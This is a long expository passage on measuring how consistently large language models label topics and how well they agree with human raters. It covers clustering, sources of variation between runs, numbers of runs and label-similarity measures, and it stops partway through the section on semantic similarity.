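# How reliable are large language models as labellers of topics? Measuring run-to-run consistency and agreement with human raters

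## What it means for a topic label to be reliable

A topic label is a short name, usually one to five words, for what a document or a group of documents is about. A label is reliable to the degree that the labelling gives the same result when someone repeats it or when another rater does it. Research databases use topic labels to help people browse and search, and companies use them to sort customer feedback. Experts traditionally wrote the labels by hand, which is impractical for a collection with thousands of groups. Large language models (LLMs) now do much of this work. Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, point to OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications, and CiteSpace, a program for mapping research literature, as services that already label topics with LLMs.

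In *Generative AI for automatic topic labelling*, Kozlowski, Pradier and Benz (2026) used software to sort 34,797 articles by biology professors in Switzerland into just over a hundred clusters of similar documents and produce ten keywords for each cluster. One cluster had the keywords "carbon", "forests", "co2", "forest", "ecosystem", "vegetation", "climate", "biomass", "ecosystems" and "photosynthesis". The researchers gave those ten words to three LLMs, told them that the collection was about biology and had 100 topics, and asked for a label, once with a limit of one word and once with a limit of three.

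| LLM | One word | One to three words |
|---|---|---|
| flan (Google, open source) | ecosystem | biodiversity |
| GPT-4 mini (OpenAI) | carbonology | carbon ecosystems |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | carbon | carbon cycle in forests |

All six labels come from the same ten words. GPT-4o produced both "carbon" and "carbon cycle in forests" from prompts that differed only in the word limit, and it exceeded the longer limit. "Carbonology" is a made-up word. "Biodiversity" and "carbon cycle in forests" will give readers quite different ideas of what these papers study. On the researchers' scale from 1 to 5, the labels range from 2 for "carbon" to 5 for "carbon cycle in forests". These differences come from the choice of model and prompt, but sending one of the models the same prompt again can also produce a different label.

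### From documents to keywords to names

The keywords came from a topic model, an algorithm that finds recurring subjects in a collection of documents without being given a list of subjects in advance. *Probabilistic topic models* (Blei, 2012) explains the simplest kind, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), through an imaginary way of writing. A topic is a set of probabilities over a fixed vocabulary, so a genetics topic gives high probability to "dna" and "gene". To write a document, one draws a mixture of topics, say half genetics, a third evolution and the rest data analysis, and then produces each word by drawing a topic from the mixture and a word from that topic. LDA assumes that the documents arose this way and works backwards to the topics that probably produced them. When Blei fitted LDA with 100 topics to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*, "human", "genome", "dna", "genetic"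 and "genes" were the most probable words in one of the resulting topics. The algorithm has no information about genetics, so a person has to supply the name "genetics" for that topic.

Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, proposed a different approach, which Kozlowski and colleagues followed. The program turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Distances between lists this long are not very informative, so the program compresses the lists and then looks for dense regions. Each dense region becomes a cluster, and documents outside these regions are left unassigned. An article on forests and climate policy could belong partly to one topic and partly to another under LDA, but BERTopic puts it in one cluster or none.

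The keywords come last. BERTopic joins all the documents of a cluster into one long text and gives each word *t* in cluster *c* a score:

$$W_{t,c} = tf_{t,c} \cdot \log\left(1 + \frac{A}{tf_t}\right)$$

Here $tf_{t,c}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, $tf_t$ is the number of times it occurs in all clusters, and $A$ is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose that $A$ is 10,000 and that "carbon" and "study" each occur 300 times in the forest cluster. If "carbon" occurs 500 times across all clusters, its score is 300 × log(21), or about 913. If "study" occurs 30,000 times, its score is 300 × log(1.33), or about 86. Words score highly when they are common in this cluster and rare elsewhere, but a list of such words may not read like a topic name.

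Murray and colleagues call a label that lists distinguishing terms a characteristic label. A descriptive label summarises what the documents are about, as a human expert would, and may contain none of those terms. For example, the characteristic terms for one of their astrophysics clusters include "standard model", "higgs", "lhc", "lepton" and "hadron collider". Its descriptive label is "Particle physics", although "particle" is not one of the terms. An LLM writes a descriptive label when the user gives it the keywords, perhaps with the titles of prominent papers, and asks for a name.

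A descriptive label is easier to read than a characteristic label but harder to reproduce. Scoring and joining keywords is a fixed procedure, so the same cluster always gets the same characteristic label, whereas an LLM given the same keywords twice may write two different names. No name fits a group of documents that have little in common, so cluster quality probably sets an upper bound on label quality, as Murray and colleagues point out.

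### Three labelling tasks

The forest-carbon labels are an example of free naming, in which the LLM receives a cluster or document and writes a label in its own words. People also use LLMs for fixed-list labelling, where the LLM chooses from a preset list, and for theme extraction, where it reads a whole collection, decides what the topics are and names them. A run is one complete execution of a task. What can change between runs differs by task, so each task needs its own test of reliability.

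In free naming, the number of possible labels is unlimited, so requiring two runs to give identical labels is too strict. An exact-match test would count "Cell biology" and "Cellular biology", a pair given by Kozlowski and colleagues, as a disagreement. A test therefore needs to measure how similar two labels are. It also needs to compare labels across clusters, because an LLM usually names one cluster at a time and so can give two clusters the same name, or a name vague enough to fit many clusters. Murray and colleagues call this a problem of across-label validity, and it can occur even when each cluster keeps its name in every run.

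Labels from a fixed list are easy to compare, since two labels are either the same category or not. But two raters choosing from a short list will often agree by chance, so researchers correct agreement figures for this. Agreement is harder to measure when a document can have several labels. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), GPT-4.1 assigned topics from a codebook to segments of US radio programmes. The model and the human reference shared at least one topic on 83 percent of segments, but a segment with one right topic and two wrong ones would still count as a match. The paper describes the labels as good enough to characterise the collection as a whole but only approximate for any single segment.

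Theme extraction is the most open-ended task. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave LLMs between 100 and 5,000 customer-support records and asked, for example, for the top five reasons customers give feedback. Each answer was a ranked list of themes with a count for each. Suppose one run reports "late delivery" with 120 records and the next reports "shipping problems" with 160. These could be the same theme with an unstable count, or the second could be broader and include damaged parcels. The tester has to decide which themes correspond before comparing any counts, so Bagal and colleagues match theme names one to one by meaning. They then compute theme churn, the share of themes in two runs that have no counterpart in the other run. If two runs list five themes each and three pair up, four of the ten themes are left over and the churn is 0.4.

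### Consistent, agreed and correct

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how well it captures what it is meant to capture. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human and machine labelling and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They argue that teams too often treat agreement among raters as proof of quality, even though raters can agree because they have all misread the concept in the same way.

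In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of that text-analysis program, Krippendorff distinguishes two forms of agreement. Labels are stable if one coder gets the same result when labelling the same documents again, and replicable if independent coders following the same written instructions get the same result. He adds accuracy, which is how well the labels match a trusted standard. Replicability is stronger evidence than stability because it also exposes differences in how people read the instructions. Accuracy would be stronger still, but trusted standards are rare.

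*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) defines an LLM coder as a specific model version, prompt and sampling configuration. By that definition, ten runs with all three unchanged come from a single rater, so agreement among them, or run-to-run consistency, is evidence only of stability. Human agreement is how closely LLM labels match people's labels or judgements. It counts as accuracy only if there is good reason to treat the human labels as the standard; otherwise, those people are simply other raters.

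Some studies report the two forms separately. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), three LLMs each labelled every item three times, using a fixed scheme for types of argument. Depending on the model, all three runs matched on 81.1 to 89.1 percent of items. The three models' most frequent labels matched on 79.2 percent. The paper states that these figures measure how consistently the models applied the scheme, not whether the labels are correct.

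Stability can mean different things for a person and a program. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) compares LLMs that each annotated ancient myths ten times in fresh sessions with an expert who annotated each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The gaps keep the expert from remembering earlier answers, but they also give the expert time to change their mind. The model runs followed each other almost immediately, so the paper treats the two results as different kinds of reliability.

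A labeller can be more consistent than another and still less accurate, as an invented example shows. A phone shop receives ten messages. Four customers dispute a charge on their bill, four have a phone that will not charge, and two are waiting for a late parcel. The topics are "billing", "product fault" and "delivery". Labeller A puts every message that contains the word "charge" under "billing". It gives the same ten labels in all five runs, so its run-to-run consistency is perfect, but four of those labels are wrong. Labeller B goes by the meaning of each message but mislabels one in each run, a different one each time. Any two of its runs agree on only eight messages, yet each run gets nine right.

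Repetition helps B and does nothing for A. If the shop takes the most frequent label over five runs, B's slips vanish and all ten labels are correct, while A still has four wrong. A second labeller with the same habit as A would agree with it completely, so a check between raters would also find nothing amiss. The same logic governs physical measurement. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, write each measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error:

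$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches the true height. But men and women both overstate their heights on dating websites, men by more, so averaging any number of those reports does not remove the exaggeration.

When a model names topics freely, no single label is correct, since "carbon cycle in forests" and "forest carbon cycling" would both do. A label is valid if it would lead an informed reader to the right documents, which repeated runs of the prompt cannot test. Kozlowski and colleagues had to check the label "carbon ecosystems" because it resembles "blue carbon ecosystems", a term for marine and coastal environments. They accepted it after finding that representative abstracts covered forests and not coasts.

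### Why the same request gives different labels

An LLM writes a label one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it computes a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. As Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, set out, the scores become probabilities through

$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{t' \in \mathcal{V}} \exp(z_{t'}/T)}$$

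The program then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. The temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the token with the highest score. Suppose the only serious candidates for the first word of a label are "Forest", with a score of 2, and "Carbon", with a score of 1. "Forest" then has a probability of 73 percent at a temperature of 1, 88 percent at 0.5 and 62 percent at 2. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so one run may produce "Forest carbon cycling" and another "Carbon cycle in forests", which are worded differently but mean nearly the same thing.

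In fixed-list labelling, the same randomness shows mainly in borderline cases. A message about a plainly wrong bill gets "billing" in practically every run, because that category has nearly all the probability. A complaint about paying extra for express delivery when the parcel came late could get "billing" in one run and "delivery" in the next. Camuffo and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt's wording or layout also shift the probabilities and can change the label in such cases. Lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to choose the most probable token, though Bagal and colleagues cite several studies in which outputs varied even under settings that should have made them repeatable.

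### What depends on the labels

A reader can ignore one odd label, but labels are usually put to further use. Bagal and colleagues describe how theme names become the categories of a company's dashboard, how their ranking guides product plans and how their counts decide what staff attend to first. Researchers turn labels into variables and look for trends in them. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, therefore hold that conclusions from labelled texts deserve trust only after the labels have been shown to be reliable. Otherwise the data may reflect the quirks of whoever produced them.

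In the phone shop example, a consistent error can create a false trend. Labeller A reports eight billing messages and no product faults. If the number of customers with faulty batteries doubles in the next quarter and nothing else changes, A reports twelve billing messages, and the dashboard shows a 50 percent rise in billing complaints that never happened. Labeller B's errors would make the counts less accurate but would not produce a false trend of that size. Camuffo and colleagues point out that in statistical research, a model that is right 95 percent of the time can still badly distort an estimate if its errors are related to the thing being studied. In their own tests on business texts, choices as minor as how a prompt was worded or which model was used changed results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

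Inconsistent labels cause their own problems, especially in theme extraction. Suppose a company extracts themes from its feedback every month, and "slow refunds" is on the list in May but not in June. Customers may have stopped complaining about refunds, or the LLM may have put those complaints under "billing" this time. The company cannot tell which happened from the two lists alone. Running the LLM several times on the May feedback would show how often "slow refunds" drops off the list when the feedback has not changed.

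## Setting up repeated runs

Repeating the theme extraction on the May feedback shows how unstable the list is only if nothing else changes between runs. The tester therefore first fixes the input, the prompt, the model version and the settings. The input is the exact text sent to the model, including the order of the records for theme extraction, and the clusters, their keywords and any sample titles for free naming. The prompt includes the instructions on answer format. The settings include the temperature, the limit on answer length and, for models that reason before they answer, the amount of reasoning.

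Software can do much of the record-keeping for repeated runs. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) present dhAIBench, a program that runs LLMs on labelling tasks and saves the prompts, settings and answers. They used it for 293 runs of 48 models on nine tasks, including deciding what function the word "like" has in a snippet of conversation.

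The tester also fixes the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the labels look stable would overstate their stability. Each request goes out in a new session, because the model may copy an earlier label if it is still in the conversation. The tester turns off any cache that returns stored answers to repeated requests, since it would produce perfect consistency without running the model.

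### Invalid answers and raw outputs

Some answers will not be usable labels. Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, asked 14 models to label financial news as "positive" or "negative", and 2.37 percent of the answers were something else, such as "neutral" or "unsure". They scored these cases in two ways, either dropping the invalid answers or counting them against the model. If a model labels one article five times and gives two "positive" answers and three invalid ones, agreement is 100 percent by the first method and 40 percent by the second. Reporting both figures shows how much the result depends on the scoring method.

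Resending a request after a lost connection does no harm, but resending it because the answer was invalid changes the measurement. For example, when a phone-shop customer complains about paying extra for express delivery of a late parcel, the model might answer "billing/delivery", which is not on the list, in four runs out of ten. If a program resends the request until it gets a listed category, it will record ten valid labels and lose the sign that this message falls between two categories.

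Retries can improve labels, so a company may want them in its finished system, but the tester needs a record of the first answer as well as the last. In one dhAIBench task, models had to give the dictionary headword for each word of an Old English text. A separate program compared each answer with a dictionary and, for 3,418 of 36,998 answers, either tidied the spelling or asked the model to choose again from similar headwords. Because the logs held the first answers, Tichý and colleagues could work out that these interventions corrected 2,715 wrong answers and made 220 right ones wrong.

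Raw outputs also help explain strange scores. In another dhAIBench task, models had to modernise the spelling of early printed English. Most got more than 97 percent of the words right, but gpt-oss-120b scored 32 percent. It had written remarks such as "no_change" in the field meant for the modern spelling, and sometimes gave the correct spelling only in its explanation. Its low score therefore came largely from the format of its answers and was a poor measure of how well it could modernise spelling.

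### Separating the sources of variation

Labels can change for at least five reasons. A tester can isolate each of them by changing one thing at a time.

| Source of variation | What the tester changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nothing: repeats the request at the working temperature, then at 0 | Input, prompt, model version |
| The provider's servers | Nothing: repeats the request at temperature 0 | Input, prompt, model version |
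| Prompt wording | The wording, with the meaning kept | Input, model version, settings |
| Model updates | The model version or the date | Input, prompt, settings |
| Clustering | The random starting point of the clustering | Documents, prompt, model version, settings |

Repeated runs at the working temperature vary because of both sampling and the servers, while runs at temperature 0 vary mainly because of the servers. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much variation sampling adds.

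Tichý and colleagues tested three models at six temperatures on 115 examples of "like". They measured the agreement between repeated runs with kappa, which is 1 when the labels are identical and 0 when they agree no more than chance would give. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of 1 at temperatures of 0 and 0.5, falling to 0.88 at 2. GLM-5.1's kappa stayed between 0.89 and 0.92 up to a temperature of 1. At 1.5 it dropped to 0.74, and 28 of the model's 345 answers failed, mostly because the program could not read their format. DeepSeek-V4 Pro Thinking failed on every item at 1.5. Gemini was the most repeatable of the three at low temperatures, but its labels were less accurate. With so few items and as few as two runs at a setting, small differences in kappa may be noise.

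DeepSeek's kappa was between 0.77 and 0.80 at every temperature from 0 to 1, so lowering the temperature to 0 did little for its consistency. Testers cannot lower the temperature on some models. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 does not let users set one. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, so a script that asks for 0 may run at another value without raising an error. The remaining option is to repeat the task at the default settings. In three such runs in the GPT-5 study, the overall success rate stayed close to 96 percent, but this average hid changes in the number of valid test cases for 10 of the 43 requirements.

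### Why hosted models vary at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same text every time. Atil, Aykent and colleagues tested this on five models accessed over the internet in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025). They set the temperature to 0, fixed the seed (the number that starts the random number generator) and sent the questions from eight multiple-choice tasks ten times. They counted the questions on which all ten replies had identical text, and the questions on which all ten replies chose the same answer. For GPT-4o, the two counts were far apart when the prompt included a few worked examples.

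| Task | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Does a route end where it began? | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| Public relations | 92.7% | 37.3% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The middle column is the relevant one for fixed-list labelling. Free naming is closer to the right-hand column because the text itself is the label, although most topic labels are far shorter than these replies. This difference matters because Atil and colleagues found that models were less stable when they wrote more. Accuracy also varied between identical runs, by as much as 15 percentage points on some tasks. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones.

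When the researchers ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own hardware without the usual techniques for speeding it up, every run matched. This suggested that the variation came from how providers serve models, though the researchers could only speculate about the details. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, concluded that the main cause is the changing load on the servers (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the chip splits up long sums. Computers round at each step, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000.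 Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

Such differences are tiny and rarely matter when one token is clearly the most probable. But if "Forest" and "Carbon" are almost tied as the first word of a label, a rounding difference can decide between them and change the whole label. *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. Fixing the seed did not prevent this, because a seed controls only the random draws, and there are none at temperature 0.

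People who run a model themselves can remove this source of variation with software that gives the same result whatever the batch size, as SGLang now does. Users of a hosted model can only measure it. The blogger zansara points out that OpenAI describes its seed setting as a best effort and returns a system fingerprint, a code that helps users notice when its servers have changed. This fingerprint is worth saving with every output.

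### Rewording the prompt

Running one prompt ten times doesn't show how the labels would change if the prompt were worded differently. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2025) introduces a test for this, the Prompt Stability Score. The test first measures stability under a single wording. The program has the LLM label up to 500 texts 30 times with the original prompt, then calculates Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected agreement score with a maximum of 1.

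The program then uses a second model, PEGASUS, to paraphrase the prompt. PEGASUS has a temperature separate from the labelling LLM's. At low values its paraphrases stay close to the original, and at high values they may make no sense. Barrie and colleagues generated ten paraphrases at each of 25 temperatures from 0.1 to 5.0, and had the LLM label the texts three times with each paraphrase. They left the instruction about the answer format unchanged, so that the score would reflect only changes to the task description.

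They tried this with GPT-3.5 on twelve labelling tasks from political and news texts. Under the original wording, alpha was above 0.8 for most tasks. It generally fell as the paraphrases moved away from the original, as expected when a paraphrase is garbled. But for several tasks it fell quickly even at low paraphrasing temperatures, and many of the low-scoring prompts still had their original meaning. One of the weakest tasks was guessing how people had voted from profiles that left out their party and ideology. A newer OpenAI model was more stable on the other weak tasks but hardly better on this one, probably because the profiles did not contain enough information for a firm answer.

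Of the tasks in the study, sorting survey answers by topic is the closest to topic labelling. The model's answers seemed very unstable until the researchers removed those in the wrong format, which made the scores much higher. The model had often written a sentence such as "This text is about the environment" when the prompt asked for the code 40.

Barrie and colleagues suggest looking into any prompt that scores below 0.8 and reading the paraphrases that did badly before drawing conclusions. They also warn against editing the paraphrases until the score looks good. The full set of tests cost about $158. Running them on a random 2 percent of the data cost about $3 and showed the same broad pattern for most tasks.

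### When the model changes

A hosted model can change or disappear between two rounds of labelling. OpenAI's developer pages list a shutdown date of August 10, 2026 for the undated "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" and April 1, 2027 for the dated "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13", less than 17 months after the date in its name. Using a dated version protects a study from unannounced replacement until the provider shuts that version down. After that, nobody can repeat the runs, and saved outputs are the only evidence of what the model did. Researchers who need to repeat a study years later are better off with a model whose files they can download and keep.

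To measure the effect of an update, the tester labels a fixed set of items several times with the old version and several times with the new one. Agreement between versions is hard to interpret without knowing the agreement within each. If two runs of the old version match on 95 percent of items and an old run matches a new run on 94 percent, the update changed almost nothing. If an old run matches a new one on only 80 percent, the update changed a good deal. The tester can only make this comparison while the old version is still available.

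### Re-running the clustering

Free naming depends on an earlier clustering step, which can also vary between runs. LDA starts from random guesses about which topic each word belongs to, and the step in BERTopic that compresses the embeddings also uses random numbers unless the user fixes the seed. If the clusters change, the labels will change even if the LLM is perfectly consistent. The tester therefore saves one clustering and repeats only the naming, then repeats the clustering from different starting points and names each result. With ten clusterings and ten rounds of naming for each, differences between labels within a clustering come from the LLM, while differences across clusterings also include the effect of the clusters. In theme extraction, the LLM finds and names the topics in one step, so the two effects can't be separated.

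Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Reliability of Topic Modeling*, measured how much LDA varies between runs by fitting it 100 times from different starting points. They scored the results with McDonald's omega, a statistic from psychological testing that estimates how much of the variation comes from a structure that all the runs share. Its maximum is 1, and by a common rule of thumb, values under 0.7 are questionable and values under 0.6 are poor. On artificial texts built from 200 topics, omega was 0.69 when LDA was fitted with 20 topics, 0.69 with 50 and 0.57 with 100. On 5,223 real complaints about cryptocurrency companies, it was higher, at 0.92, 0.82 and 0.75, and fell as the number of topics rose.

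The usual check compares two runs by pairing up their topics and counting the pairs whose most probable words are similar enough. In a small test by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, nine of ten runs placed each document firmly in one topic, while the tenth split almost every document evenly between two. The usual check still gave a perfect score because it ignores how documents divide among topics. Counting the documents in each topic would not have revealed the odd run either, because it assigned 5,069 of the 10,000 documents to the first topic and the others assigned 5,066.

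Even topics that return in every run may be wrong. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, generated 50 artificial collections of 1,000 documents from ten known topics to compare LDA's output with the truth. They fitted LDA 50 times to each collection. In most conditions, the topics from different fits resembled one another more than they resembled the true topics, even when the researchers set the correct number of topics.

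The exception was a set of topics with no words in common. For these, the ten most probable words LDA found matched the true ones at least as closely as they matched each other from run to run, though LDA still got the full set of probabilities wrong. An LLM labeller is usually given only the top words, which are probably a sound basis for a name if the topics in a collection are sharply distinct. Topics in real collections usually overlap, however, and keywords that recur in every run may then still describe a topic that does not match any real subject in the documents.

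### How many runs

The number of runs depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose the question is whether a single label, such as the name of one cluster, is stable. Let *p* be the probability that a run gives a different label. If the runs are independent, the probability that *n* runs all give the same label is $(1-p)^n$. The largest *p* that would still produce such a result at least 5 percent of the time is the 95 percent upper bound:

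$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If five runs all give the same label, the upper bound on the share of future runs that give a different one is about 45 percent. The bound falls to about 26 percent with ten identical labels and 14 percent with twenty, and lowering it to 5 percent takes 59. A label that changes in one run out of ten has a 59 percent chance of staying the same across five runs and a 35 percent chance across ten.

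Few people will run a task 59 times for every label, and often they do not need to. If the question is how stable the labels are on average, many items with a few runs each will answer it. Megahed and colleagues worked out how many items by adapting a sample-size formula from psychological testing:

$$n_{\text{items}} = \frac{z^2 C}{E^2}$$

*E* is the acceptable margin of error, which they set at 0.10. *z* depends on the level of confidence and is 1.645 for 90 percent, but they raised it to about 2.43 to allow for testing up to seven models, since each extra model is another chance of a misleading result. *C* comes from published tables and depends on the agreement statistic, the number of categories and the number of runs. With two categories and five runs, the formula gave 216, 847 or 1,317 items, depending on which of three agreement statistics they used. They took the largest figure and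 settled on 1,350 news articles. By the same reasoning, testing one model would require only about 600. They chose five runs because an odd number avoids ties between two categories and because five was affordable.

Each of the 14 models labelled every article five times at temperature 0. For most models, all five labels matched on 88 to 98 percent of articles. The least consistent was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 76.2 percent. These averages over many articles are fairly precise, but the 45 percent bound still applies to any one article with five matching labels. The task also had only two categories, and a list of twenty topics gives a model more labels to switch between. Despite their consistency, all the models were close to chance at predicting how a company's share price would move relative to the market on the next trading day.

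### Intervals for scores that compare runs

In free naming and theme extraction, testers usually compare every run with every other run and average the scores. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten runs give 45. These 45 scores are not independent, so a margin of error can't be calculated as if they were separate observations. Each run belongs to nine of the pairs, and a single odd run lowers all nine scores.

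Suppose nine runs produce identical themes and one produces a rather different list. The 36 pairs without the odd run score 1, and the nine pairs with it score 0.4, for an average of 0.88. The standard formula for 45 independent observations gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.95. This is far too narrow, since the whole drop from 1 comes from just one of the ten runs.

The remedy is to resample whole runs, using a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap. The tester draws ten runs at random from the original ten, putting each back after drawing it, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. They then average the scores of all the pairs in the new set, leaving out any pair that matches a run with its own copy, since that would always score 1. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the averages forms the interval, which here is about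 0.67 to 1. Some sets contain the odd run three times and about a third omit it, which reflects how little ten runs can show about how often an odd result occurs.

Resampling also avoids the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. When Atil and colleagues ran two models 20 times on college mathematics, the accuracy scores did not follow a bell curve. If the documents are a sample from a larger collection, the tester resamples them too, because a different sample might have been easier or harder to label. Resampling cannot account for conditions the runs did not include, so ten runs on one afternoon give an interval only for that prompt, that model version and perhaps that afternoon's server load.

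## Scoring how alike two labels are

After ten runs of a free-naming task, the tester has ten labels for each cluster and needs to score how alike they are. Two pairs of labels can be used to compare the measures. "Cell biology" and "cellular biology" name the same topic in different words. "Gun control" and "gun rights" belong to the same political dispute, but a reader would expect different articles under each. A good measure should score the biology pair much higher than the gun pair.

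### Counting identical labels

The simplest measures check only whether two labels are identical. The program first converts every label to lower case and removes punctuation, so "Cell Biology" and "cell biology" count as the same. If ten runs then name one cluster "cell biology" seven times and "cellular biology" three times, these measures treat the two names as different labels.

The number of distinct labels is 2. Kozlowski and colleagues used this count, averaged over all their topics, to compare models across 20 runs. It is easy to explain, but a split of nine to one would also give 2, and the count tends to grow with the number of runs, so counts from ten runs and twenty runs are not comparable. It can also make a poor labeller look good. Flan scored as the most stable of their three models largely because it reused a small set of labels for many topics. They therefore also counted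 how many different labels each model produced across all topics. GPT-4 mini came close to giving every topic its own label when the prompt allowed up to three words.

The share of the most common label is 7/10, or 0.70. Unlike the number of distinct labels, the share depends on how often a label occurs, but it is 0.70 whether the other three runs all produce "cellular biology" or produce three unrelated labels.

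Pairwise exact match takes every possible pair of runs and gives the proportion in which the two labels are identical. If label *l* occurs $n_l$ times in *n* runs, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_l n_l(n_l-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If seven runs give one label and three give another, the score is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9) = 48/90, or 0.53. If the other three runs each give a different label, it drops to 42/90, or 0.47. The score estimates the chance that two new runs would give the same label. It is lower than the share of the most common label in the same data, so a report has to specify which of the two it gives.

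All three measures count any difference in wording as complete disagreement. Seven runs that gave "gun control" and three that gave "gun rights" would get the same scores as the biology labels.

### Comparing words and letters

Lexical similarity gives partial credit for shared words or characters. The Jaccard index divides the number of words that two labels share by the number of different words in both:

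$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"Cell biology" and "cellular biology" share one of the three different words they contain, so they score 0.33. "Gun control" and "gun rights" get the same score for the same reason, so the measure does not distinguish a rewording from a change of subject. It is also coarse for texts this short, because two labels of two words each can only score 0, 0.33 or 1.

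Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one label into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer label and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. *Auto-TA* (2025) uses this version to compare themes written by people and by LLMs. Turning "cell biology" into "cellular biology" takes four insertions, and the longer label has 16 characters including the space, so the similarity is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. For the gun pair it is 1 − 7/11, or 0.36.

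That order depends on how the labels happen to be spelled, even though it looks right. "Immigration" and "emigration" have opposite meanings but score 0.82 because they are only two edits apart. "Cytology", an older name for cell biology, scores only 0.50 against "cell biology".

ROUGE is a family of measures for comparing automatic summaries with human ones. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the usual combined score is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*). Both of the example pairs have one word in common, so both get 2 × 1/(2 + 2) = 0.50. Taking account of word order makes sense for long summaries but can give similar labels a low score. Murray and colleagues use the pair "black hole physics" and "physics of black holes" to argue against exact matching. This pair scores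 only 2/7, or 0.29, because the two words the labels share come in opposite orders, so the longest common sequence is one word.

Two related measures come from the evaluation of machine translation. BLEU counts shared sequences of up to four words. A two-word label has no sequences of three or four words, so the standard formula doesn't work unless the software applies a correction, which then affects the score. *SFT-TA* (2025) describes METEOR as also matching words with the same stem and synonyms listed in a dictionary. This would help with "forest" and "forests", but a general dictionary may lack the vocabulary of a specialist field.

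The choice of measure changes the result a good deal. The table gives each measure's score for each pair of labels, and its average score over all 45 pairs of runs when ten runs split seven to three between those labels.

| Measure | "Cell biology" and "cellular biology" | "Gun control" and "gun rights" | Ten runs, biology labels | Ten runs, gun labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
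| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Edit distance | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The consistency of the same ten biology labels ranges from 0.53 to 0.88, depending on the measure. Even the gun labels reach 0.70 or more on two of the measures, mostly because 24 of the 45 pairs are identical and score 1 on any measure.

### Comparing meanings

Semantic similarity relies on embeddings, which should place "cytology" near "cell biology" even though they have no word in common. BERTScore gives each word its own embedding, which also depends on the words around it. It pairs every word in one label with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. For a label *x* with *m* words and a label *y* with *n* words,

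$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \, \mathrm{sim}(x_i, y_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \, \mathrm{sim}(x_i, y_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

When "gun control" is compared with "gun rights", "gun" is matched with "gun" and "control" probably with "rights". If the first match has a similarity near 1 and the second has a similarity of *s*, the score is about (1 + *s*)/2. The score therefore can't fall much below one half even if *s* is 0, and in practice *s* is well above 0.

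Alokaili, Aletras and Stevenson (2020), in *Automatic Generation of Topic Labels*, show that BERTScore can have a narrow range. They trained a neural network to write topic labels and compared each label with a set of labels that people had rated highly, keeping the score of the closest one. The best version of the network averaged 0.929, while using the topic's two most probable words as its label scored 0.902. The network's labels included "the" for a topic about family members and "and" for one about arteries, so an average above 0.9 does not guarantee good labels.

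The commonest semantic measure uses one embedding for the whole label. The cosine similarity of embeddings **a** and **b** is

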